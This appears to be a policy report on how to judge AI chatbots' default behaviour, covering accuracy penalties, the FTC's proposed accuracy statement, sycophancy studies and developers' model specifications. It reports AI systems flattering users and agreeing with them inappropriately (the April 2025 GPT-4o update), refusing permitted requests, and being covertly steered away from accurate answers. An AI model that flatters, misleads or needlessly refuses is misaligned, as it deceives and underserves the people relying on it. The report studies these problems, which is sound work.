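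A tester who checked the answer about the drug sentence by sentence would find no errors, even though it omits the figure for the dummy pill. It would be better to ask readers how much they think the drug helps and compare their estimates with those of readers who also saw that figure. That works because the drug's effect has a true value. If someone types "tell me about immigration", a tester can check what the reader believes about the number of arrivals, but the reader's overall attitude has no true value.

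This is a reason to judge a model's handling of evidence separately from its opinions. *Assessing Political Bias in AI Systems* (Rozado and Tetlock, 2026) proposes a framework for separating a model's viewpoint preferences from its epistemic integrity, which roughly means treating evidence honestly whichever side it helps. Suppose two chatbots answer a question about the minimum wage. One says that it favours $15 an hour but accurately describes the studies that found job losses. The other expresses no opinion and leaves those studies out. A test that only asked for opinions would pass the second chatbot and mark down the first, even though the first was honest about the evidence.

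An accuracy standard can require integrity without specifying which opinions a model may express. Approval from raters can't establish integrity, even if the raters are representative of the whole country. Rozado and Tetlock, quoted by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warn that a model trained on such ratings would probably still reproduce the society's current norms and biases.

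### Choosing a penalty for error

Even if every question had a right answer, somebody would have to decide what a model should do when it is unsure. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer, loses k points for a wrong one, and gets 0 for abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. If its chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p).

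This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when

p > k/(1 + k).

| Penalty k | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score from answering at a 60% chance | Better choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 4 | 80% | −1.0 | Abstain |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 4, one wrong answer cancels out four right ones, which might suit questions about medicine doses. The choice of penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how easily the user can check it, so the facts being asked about do not determine it.

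Abstaining can also harm the user, for example when they have nobody else to ask. If abstaining loses a points, the threshold falls to (k − a)/(1 + k), so with k = 4 and a = 1 the model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 60%. Applying the threshold also requires the model to estimate that chance, and an overconfident model will guess too often under any penalty above zero.

A tester can measure how often a model guesses by looking only at the questions it did not answer correctly. If it gave wrong answers to 60 of 100 such questions and abstained on the other 40, its guessing rate is 60%.

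This rate is easy to mistake for the share of all the model's answers that are wrong. It also leaves out lucky guesses, because they count as correct answers.

The next table compares two imaginary models that take the same 1,000 questions. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at k = 0 | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which guesses on 60% of the rest | 600 | 240 | 160 | 600 | 360 | −360 |
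| B, which guesses on 10% of the rest | 500 | 50 | 450 | 500 | 450 | 300 |

Model A answers more questions correctly, and it scores higher if the penalty is below about 0.53. Above that, model B scores higher. Either developer could therefore cite a score to support a claim that its model is more accurate. A model can also guess at a high rate when it lacks the answer and still make few errors. If it answered 950 of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 60% of the other 50, it would give 30 wrong answers, fewer than model B.

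### The FTC's proposal

In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The Commission took until 1 July 2026 to release a proposal, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it approved by two votes to none. The proposal interprets Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the Commission's usual test, a company deceives people if what it says, does or leaves out is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions.

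The Commission's argument starts from advertising. It says AI companies have told consumers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to produce the best output possible within the limits of technology and resources. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, a trade-press account, the evidence includes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The Commission also cites a figure that over 90% of users do not fact-check AI answers further. It concludes that consumers reasonably expect answers meant to be true and accurate.

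A company may therefore deceive consumers, whatever its motive, if it secretly steers its model towards an objective that they neither asked for nor expect. The Commission's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Commission does not consider false answers caused by technological limits to violate Section 5 by themselves, although a company may break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur. The Commission also accepts that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. It exempts cybersecurity measures and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment does not protect.

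A company can also avoid liability by telling users clearly that its model puts other objectives ahead of the ones they asked for or would expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a single notice that later advertising obscures. The further the model departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

The main example of a state law is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The Commission says the original version gave AI companies broad duties to avoid outputs with a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for a protected group, even if unintended. Colorado has since replaced it with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Commission thinks the new law "poses many of the same concerns", because a developer may be liable when its customers use a model in a discriminatory way. The Commission fears that developers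 will quietly alter accurate outputs to avoid that liability. In its view, obeying a state law is no defence to deception, and federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers.

The public comment period closed on 31 July. After that date, PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reported that the Commission had not finalized the statement or said when it might. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, a podcast available in late September, the lawyer Anthony DiResta still called the statement a proposal. Any later version should appear under the Commission's file number, P264200.

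### Whether consumers expect the best output

Many respondents criticize the idea of a best output. Like Grimmelmann and colleagues, ZwillGen argues that a model has no natural state for developers to disturb. It adds that no external standard identifies the best answer to most requests. It asks whether the Commission would say that a developer who trains a model not to flatter users is overriding what users want or preventing inaccuracy.

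This reply defeats any version of the proposal that compares a steered model with an unsteered one. It is weaker against a version that compares the product with what the company promised, because a promise can provide a baseline even if the technology doesn't. That version depends on whether companies have made the promise the Commission attributes to them.

In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) doubts that they have. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, the legal term for vague boasts that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. The Commission's own rules generally require evidence, such as a consumer survey, before it can find an implied promise that an advertisement's wording doesn't make clear. The proposal contains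 no such survey. The figure on fact-checking suggests that people rely on chatbots, but they may still expect a balance between accuracy, safety, legality and tone.

ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, adds that the companies warn users about errors. OpenAI, for example, says that accuracy "will never reach 100%". These warnings are a good answer to anyone who claims that a company promised perfection, but a poor answer to a complaint of secret steering, because a user can know that a chatbot makes mistakes without knowing that its developer introduces some of them on purpose.

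Sayyed's complaint that the Commission is inconsistent is harder to dismiss. The Commission gives equity and "left-wing ideology" as examples of improper objectives, but exempts some safety refusals without analysing whether they deceive anyone. A person who meets an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what they asked for. Consumers may well expect steering for safety but not for equity or ideology, but the Commission would need evidence of that.

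### Free speech

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that the First Amendment bars the government from judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. They ask readers to imagine an agency announcing that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They warn that a future Commission could use the same power against what models say about climate science or vaccines.

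Supreme Court decisions give this argument considerable support. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as expression, and said it is not the government's job to correct the balance of private speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about receiving the Congressional Medal of Honor, it refused to create a general exception to First Amendment protection for false statements. Neither case was about generative AI. ICLE thinks that training a model and reviewing its outputs plainly involve protected editorial judgment, whereas Sayyed considers the question open.

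Arnold & Porter expects the Commission to answer that it targets misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. ICLE accepts that the Commission can act against false advertising for AI products. So the constitutional objection is strong when an official grades a chatbot's account of American history, but much weaker when an official checks whether a company's advertisement was true. For the advertising case, a newspaper that advertised "we never alter official statistics" and then altered them would be a closer comparison than the newspaper in the three organisations' example.

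The government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but a company may dispute that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy. The three organisations suggest that a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive a legal challenge, since the text already exists and nobody has to characterise it. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. Such a law would have exposed an instruction like the one Gemini apparently received to vary people's ethnicity, but it would not reveal steering done during training.

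### Colorado and the cost of correcting bias

In its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC says that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state AI law. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, says that consumers may reasonably expect AI products to obey laws against discrimination. The ACLU also distinguishes a chatbot's speech from the use of AI to choose tenants or employees, which is conduct that states can regulate.

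Sayyed and ICLE reach a similar conclusion about conflict with federal law. Even if Colorado's law led a company to alter its model, the company could obey the law and tell users about the alteration. The Commission says that adequate disclosure can avert deception, which undermines its claim that the two laws conflict. Arnold & Porter suggests, as a possible answer, that state laws push companies into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That would be a practical problem, but companies could still comply with both laws. Courts will decide the matter, because a policy statement cannot override state law by itself.

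The Commission also assumes that correcting bias reduces accuracy. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes this on behalf of low-income consumers, and ZwillGen offers facial recognition as a counterexample. Early systems were trained mostly on the faces of white men and worked less well on women and people with darker skin. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 70% for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 96.1%, and retraining it on a wider range of faces could raise that figure and make the system fairer.

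However, correction can also make predictions less accurate, as Danks and London's cases of legally protected characteristics show. Whether a particular correction makes a model more accurate has to be measured, and neither the Commission nor its critics can settle it in advance for every product.

### The best case for the proposal

Some commenters accept much of what the Commission wants. FDD broadly supports the proposal and would also require companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by an adversarial government. Sayyed agrees that Section 5 covers AI products, that a company's motive is irrelevant, that fine print cannot correct a misleading advertisement, and that honest errors deserve different treatment. Sayyed also agrees that a company can deceive consumers through a hidden, material difference between what it says about its system and what it designed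 the system to do.

Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot never changes facts to suit an agenda, and its engineers secretly train the chatbot to understate crime figures by 10%. The Commission could prove its case with the advertisement, the engineers' instructions and the official statistics. It would not need to decide how much crime matters or which party has the better policy. ICLE relies on competition to discipline inaccurate chatbots, and cites how quickly Google responded to criticism of Gemini. But anybody could see what was wrong with Gemini's pictures. Hardly any users would notice that a crime figure was 10% too low, and those who didn't would have no reason to switch to a competitor.

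Sayyed would limit the proposal to claims that somebody can verify, such as a claim that a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. That would answer most of the objections about opinion and viewpoint. The narrower proposal would also resemble cases the Commission already brings, such as its action against Workado for misrepresenting the accuracy of a tool that detects AI-written text.

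Even this narrower rule would have trouble with honest error. PYMNTS notes that the Commission has no test for telling an honest mistake from a deliberate one, and some mistakes fall in between because developers set the penalty for error in training. A developer that rewards guessing chooses to have more falsehoods, though not any particular one. ZwillGen regards that choice as a normal engineering trade-off, and in a product for pub quizzes it would be one. But if the same developer advertised a medical chatbot that "admits when it doesn't know", the Commission could compare that promise with how often the chatbot guesses.

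## Taking the user's intention as the standard

Many requests have more than one accurate answer, and the user seems the obvious person to choose among them. On this view, a model should act as its user's faithful agent, so a good answer is the one the user wanted and a default is a guess about which one that was.

### Search engines as advisers

In *Speech Engines*, Grimmelmann (2014) compared a search engine to a trusted adviser, which should take on the user's aims, do the research, recommend some websites and leave the decision to the user. Grimmelmann had already rejected search neutrality in 2010. The paper also objected to two existing theories because both leave out the user. One treated a search engine as a conduit that should carry every website's message impartially, and the other treated it as an editor, free to publish its own opinions about websites.

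An adviser owes loyalty to the person it advises. If someone searches for discount dingos and the search engine recommends DingoBarn because the shop secretly pays it a 5% commission, the engine has abused that person's trust, even if DingoBarn is cheap. Grimmelmann takes the details of this duty from the law of agency, which requires an agent to avoid conflicts of interest, act with care, keep confidences and disclose important facts.

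The user's intention gives a baseline without assuming that any website is objectively best. Tastes are subjective, but what a particular user's tastes are is a matter of fact. A ranking is therefore an estimate of something real, like a weather forecast, and can be made honestly or dishonestly. A search company misleads its users if it puts one site first while knowing that most of them would prefer another.

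The idea fits some complaints about chatbots very well. A chatbot that refuses a request for a white veterinarian isn't doing its job as the user's agent. Ambiguous requests are harder. Google's guidelines for its search raters give the example of "mercury", which could mean a car brand, a planet or a chemical element. A search engine can list pages about all three, but a chatbot asked to write a poem about mercury has to pick one. Chatbots now also answer questions like "What job shall I take?", and Grimmelmann thought that a search engine which did so would be usurping the user's decision.

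Ten years later, Grimmelmann and colleagues still saw some merit in the idea but urged great caution about applying it to generative models, partly because it is so hard to tell what users want. The phrase "what users want" also has several meanings.

### Six versions of what the user wants

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow. They are easy to confuse because they usually lead to the same response, but they don't always. Suppose a user comes home from a bad meeting and types: "Write an email to my boss saying I quit. Make it brutal, and mention that Dave fiddles his expenses."

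The user wants the boss to take complaints about workload seriously, and has no evidence about Dave. When the assistant offers several drafts, the user always picks the angriest. The user has no other job to go to, and has forgotten that the company will pay a bonus in ten days to everyone still employed there.

| What the model follows | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user says | A brutal resignation, with the line about Dave |
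| Expressed intentions | What the user means | A blunt resignation that makes the complaints about workload hard to ignore |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour suggests they prefer | The angriest draft it can write |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | A draft to send in ten days, after the bonus |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Advice to find another job first |
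| Values | What the model morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | A resignation that leaves Dave out |

Gabriel finds problems with all of them. King Midas got a golden touch he did not really want because his wish was granted literally. Intentions can be mistaken or malicious. Behaviour is hard to interpret because many different preferences would explain the same choices. The user may pick angry drafts because they love angry emails, or because reading one calms them enough that they don't need to send it. Even a fully informed user might still want to hurt Dave. Interests do not settle what a person is entitled to do, since stealing can be in someone's interest.

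Gabriel favours aligning AI with moral principles, because these can let users direct the AI while limiting what they may direct it to do. Someone then has to choose the principles, and he thinks the main task is to find a fair way to choose them among people who disagree.

A faithful agent would probably write the blunt email and add a sentence about the bonus. That respects the user's decision and gives them the fact most likely to change it. A model that refused to write the email until the user found another job might serve the user's interests better, but it would be acting as a guardian.

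### How labellers guessed what users meant

In OpenAI's early work on assistants, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to make a model act as its user intends. Their paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, includes both explicit intentions, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding bias and harm.

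In practice, about 40 contractors guessed what the writers of the prompts had meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these guesses might differ from what a user intended. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also had instructions to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear. That was sensible for collecting reliable data, but a deployed model can't skip unclear requests, and its defaults matter most for those requests.

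The model therefore has to guess. Guessing what most people mean is the simplest rule, and it can be a bad one.

Suppose that on 1 March somebody tells an assistant, "Put my flight on 04/07 in my calendar." Among people who send this message, 60% mean 4 July and 40% mean 7 April. July looks like the right guess. But a person whose July flight goes into April gets a reminder three months early, checks the ticket and corrects the entry. A person whose April flight goes into July misses the plane. If the first mistake has a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 3, the expected losses are

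- July: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2
- April: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The assistant should enter April, although most people didn't mean it. More generally, if a share p of users want the commoner reading, and a wrong guess costs the others w times as much, the rarer reading is better whenever

w > p/(1 − p).

Here the right-hand side is 1.5, so a weight of 3 is enough, but someone chose that weight. A traveller who would miss a sister's wedding might choose 30. A product manager who counted each wrong entry as one complaint would choose 1, and July would then be the better default, with an expected loss of 0.4 against 0.6. Someone also chose whose messages to count, and the 60% would be different if most customers were American. Two developers could both be trying to do what users want, know equally well what users mean, and still set opposite defaults.

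The assistant could ask which date the user means. Suppose the time this takes is a loss of 0.1 for every user, and one user in ten never replies and ends up with no entry, which is an average loss of 2 for those users. The expected loss from asking is then 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3, which is lower than for either guess. If the question would hold up a long overnight job until the user woke, the loss from asking might be 0.8, and the assistant should enter April.

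The model could also enter April and tell the user that it had assumed that month. If half the people with a wrong date noticed and corrected it without further loss, the expected loss would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, the same as asking. Assumptions about small matters, such as whether to use bullet points, are rarely worth stating. A model that asked about every gap in a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old would delay the explanation too long.

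The calculation is harder when people disagree about what counts as a loss. A user who asks for "a picture of a doctor" may want one that matches their own idea of the profession or one that reflects its actual members. Grimmelmann and colleagues conclude that an instruction to vary the people shown almost certainly serves some users and thwarts others. A user who gets the wrong picture can usually ask for another, so the loss is small. People disagree more about how such pictures affect everyone else who sees them, and a calculation that counts only the user leaves those effects out.

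### When approval stands in for intention

Developers can't observe intentions directly, but they can observe whether people liked an answer. Using approval as a substitute for intention went wrong in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, made it much more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

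The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the update because of the users' favourable response.

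The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night OpenAI was changing the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

The update was a success when judged by approval in those tests. OpenAI could call it a failure because it had another baseline, its own Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That suggests asking people later whether an answer had helped. Doing so would catch some bad advice, but it might miss cases where people stay pleased with the advice for years, such as when a chatbot has talked someone out of an apology.

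This doesn't mean that raters always prefer flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim it should correct or qualify, and examined three collections of human ratings. In one, paid crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable of two answers 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In another, from people in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for the more agreeable answer was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

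The results also depended on who was rating. When a user made a mistaken moral claim, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while the raters in five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer who trains on approval is therefore choosing whose approval to use and what instructions those people rate under.

Approval can also come from an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring guides for attractive values, and the guide for "social harmony" rewarded answers that left users' factual errors uncorrected. The researchers then trained a small model on guides for 20 values they expected to encourage sycophancy. Although nobody had asked for sycophancy, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its answers, modestly more than the 36.9% when the guides favoured the opposite values.

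### Whether people want to be agreed with

In an international survey of what people expect from AI, they mentioned truthfulness more than any other value. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compare this with how people rate chatbots they have used. They gave one model four personalities. When a simulated user kept pressing it to change its answers, the "objective" version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the four. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The final emails were about equally good whichever version had helped, but with roughly 50 writers per version, the study could have missed a small difference.

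The stakes are higher when people ask about their own quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got a less agreeable one, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better and trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues report in the version published in *Science* in 2026 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

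Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people decisions of 30 kinds, such as how to invest or how much money to share, and recorded which way each person was leaning. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, compared with not talking to it, talking to the chatbot moved people away from their leanings on average and made their answers to factual tasks somewhat more accurate. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would push people further toward their leanings. People found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when Conlon and Schwardmann made it more sycophantic.

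These findings are compatible if people like roughly the amount of agreement that ordinary chatbots already give. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-sycophantic one went far beyond any product they tested. Naveed and Fain's participants also did not rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. Developers would then gain little approval by making chatbots more flattering, but would lose approval by making them less agreeable than people are used to. The same person may well say they want the truth and give a less agreeable chatbot a low rating, so a standard based on users' wishes has to specify which wish counts.

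### People who are not the user

When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the other person involved doesn't rate the answer. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, models' answers supported the writer 51% of the time on average. Many of those writers presumably wanted that support, so the answers may have followed the user's intention while being unfair to someone else.

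*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that alignment research has tended to focus on a single operator, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also consider the goals and well-being of other people. Grimmelmann relied mainly on existing law to limit what search engines owe their users. Users have no legitimate interest in finding material that the law forbids them, so loyalty does not require an engine to supply it. That limit might protect Dave, since a false accusation of theft can be defamatory, but it does not help a husband whose wife's chatbot keeps assuring her that she has no reason to apologise.

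Ouyang and colleagues dealt with the problem by counting the avoidance of harm among the user's implicit intentions. This is accurate for most users, but not for one who wants to hurt somebody. Gabriel's approach is clearer. He treats concern for other people as a limit on the user's authority, citing John Stuart Mill's principle that people may do as they like unless it harms others. The user's intention cannot justify this limit, so it needs a separate justification.

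Effects on public debate are more diffuse. If everyone who asks for a picture of a doctor gets the kind they already had in mind, no single picture does much damage, but Grimmelmann and colleagues worry that such results could distort people's shared understanding of reality. In 2014, Grimmelmann thought the similar fear of search "bubbles" was exaggerated, because people enjoy novelty and forcing unwanted results on them would be worse. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives him some support, since their chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. But it measured decisions made straight after one conversation, so it provides little evidence about what happens to a country in which millions of people consult the same few models for years.

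### A different default for each user

In its first statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities. Personalisation, which adapts the model using information about each user, seems to remove the need for a common default.

Knowing more about the user nearly settles which date to enter for the flight. If the assistant knows that a user lives in Ohio, it can be almost sure that 04/07 means 7 April. For a user in Germany, the chance that it means 4 July might be 95%. With the original weights, the expected loss is then 0.15 for July and 0.95 for April, so July is the better entry. But with the weight of 30 that the wedding guest wanted, July's expected loss rises to 1.5, above April's 0.95, and the assistant should enter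 April for the German user too. Better information about the user changes the probabilities, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

Giving a model more information about a user can also make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model. The increase averaged about 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase came from the profile matching the user. Because the users were invented and the questions were designed this way, the figures do not measure how often this happens in real conversations.

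The researchers suggest filtering or withholding user profiles when a task calls for correction. A developer could let the model use information about a person's circumstances, such as their country or first language, but not about the opinions they want confirmed. Some facts, such as a user's religion, fall into both categories. Religion is useful when the user asks what to cook for a festival, but it should not affect the answer when they ask how old the Earth is.

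Personalisation also needs a default. A person opening an app for the first time has no profile, and the chatbot must have some personality before they choose another. Steerable pluralism similarly does not determine a response until the user names a perspective. Grimmelmann suggested that search engines should let people switch off their personal filters at any time and see the results a stranger would get. A chatbot could offer the same switch, but its developer would still have to decide how it treats a stranger.

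## Taking the developer's intention as the standard

A developer chooses its chatbot's default behaviour, so one could judge that behaviour by whether it matches what the developer intended. This standard is of little use while the developer keeps its intentions private. Google explained what it had intended for Gemini's images of people only after Gemini had produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, and outsiders had no earlier statement to compare with the explanation.

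A developer that publishes a description of how its model should behave commits itself in advance, and a fault becomes a departure from that description. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a response to the first version of OpenAI's specification, the newsletter writer thezvi pointed out that readers can then tell whether OpenAI intended a model's response and whether the company got the behaviour it asked for. Readers can do this even if they think the rules are bad. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' own documents, can therefore call GPT-4o's flattery of April 2025 contrary to OpenAI's specification without first proving that flattery is wrong.

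Someone complaining about a model's behaviour can use the developer's published specification as the baseline for judging it. The specification also partly entitles them to the behaviour it describes, because the company has told the public what to expect. It does not have to say how much deviation is acceptable. OpenAI admits that its models fall short of the Model Spec, for example, but the Model Spec sets no limit on how often they may do so.

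### Who can override what

OpenAI published the newest version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, which Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm reduction, honesty and transparency, respect for human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the new text with the old one and judged the hierarchy of authority, which determines whose instructions count, fundamentally unchanged. The October 2025 version is therefore still a good guide to that hierarchy.

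That hierarchy has five levels. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a business that builds a product on its models, so an OpenAI "developer" is a deployer in this report's terms.

| Level | Who sets the rules | Who can override OpenAI's rules at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nobody | No sexual content involving minors |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI, through system messages | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
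| Developer | Deployers, with some defaults from OpenAI | Deployers, explicitly | An algebra tutor gives hints and withholds the solution |
| User | Users, with some defaults from OpenAI | Users and deployers, explicitly | The model takes an objective point of view |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Users and deployers, even by implication | The model avoids swearing, unless someone asks for a realistic pirate |

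In one of OpenAI's own examples, a pupil orders an algebra tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The correct response is another hint, because the deployer's instructions take priority over the pupil's. The tutor has failed if the standard is the user's intention, but it has worked if the standard is the developer's, and giving the solution would then be a fault.

When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one normally takes precedence. Under the new version, if a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and then asks for a lava cake, the model checks with them first. It places the order if they say they are setting the earlier instruction aside. In thezvi's opinion, people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that.

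OpenAI has also written down its view of what following a user's intention means. Its new text falls between the two ends of Gabriel's list, which ran from literal instructions to what an informed person would want. Under it, the model may point out that the user could regret an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of that regret as the user's decision.

The standard changes when OpenAI edits the Model Spec. In October 2026 the company removed most of its detailed guidance on style because, Infobae reports, it now treats each user's comments and context as evidence of how that user wants responses written. Someone complaining about a model's style in November may therefore be unable to cite a rule that was still in the document in September. The company also moved the rule on controlling side effects, such as deleted files, from root level to user level. Under the 2025 text, a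 model should follow the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI trained it on and ignore later ones, so a complaint about an older model has to specify both the model version and the Model Spec version.

An outsider cannot check everything. OpenAI says that the public version is consistent with what it intends but may leave out some details.

### Contested questions in the Model Spec

The October 2025 version prescribes different answers for different kinds of question. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should give the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If someone asks whether genocide is justified, it should say clearly that genocide is wrong. It should also avoid false neutrality on questions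 with no valid opposing view, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

For questions with several significant views, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention in proportion to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". A popular falsehood has wide acceptance but little evidence, and it is unclear from the phrase which should count for more. Proportional attention can also mean unequal space. If a 150-word answer followed acceptance alone, the 60–30–10 split in the invented minimum-wage poll would give 90 words to the case for $15, 45 to the case against and 15 to regional minimums.

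OpenAI's own model answer doesn't follow that arithmetic. When asked whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the assistant gives 54 words to the case for and 64 to the case against, although a majority in American polls usually favours raising them. Evidence might justify the split, but it looks much more like equal space. A tester who applied the general rule strictly and one who followed the example could reach different verdicts on the same answer.

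OpenAI does not consider silence a safe default either. According to the 2025 text, "Refusing to discuss a polarizing topic or event is itself a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo. Raz illustrated the same point with the father of two quarrelling children. OpenAI also acknowledges that its rule may be controversial, since a model that follows it will stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong.

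The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025), a post on a law blog, calls the February 2025 version "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral" and quotes its bans on praising violent extremism and demeaning protected groups. The description is accurate, but it would count against OpenAI only if the company had promised neutrality towards every view. A chatbot that was neutral about terrorism would probably not serve anyone better.

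The newest version is stricter about guessing a user's politics. In one example, a user who once described themselves as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The good answer presents the views of the decision's supporters and critics, while the bad one states that the court's conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs. The model can give a partisan account if the user asks for one, but it must not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. It may still use other information about the user. When comparing job offers, for instance, it can consider an earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

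The objectivity rule protects users of ChatGPT better than users of other products. Under the 2025 text, a deployer can instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should begin its answer with "No", although OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. In ChatGPT, where people expect objectivity, the model should resist such customisation by third parties, so an answer that is correct in another product can be wrong there. OpenAI relies partly on its usage policies to deal with deployers who deceive people, and partly on competition, since it expects businesses that restrict their users too much to lose them.

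### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies less on ranked rules and more on Claude's good judgement, and it explains the company's reasons at length. According to thezvi, OpenAI still writes rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and the October update has, if anything, widened the difference. Judgement should cope better with unforeseen situations, but it is harder to inspect, because a tester can more easily show that a model broke a rule than that it lacked good sense.

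The two documents largely agree on politics. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of "a judge, a mediator, or a civil servant", who serves people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Deployers can change some of these defaults. Anthropic adds that balance does not excuse vagueness where the evidence is clear.

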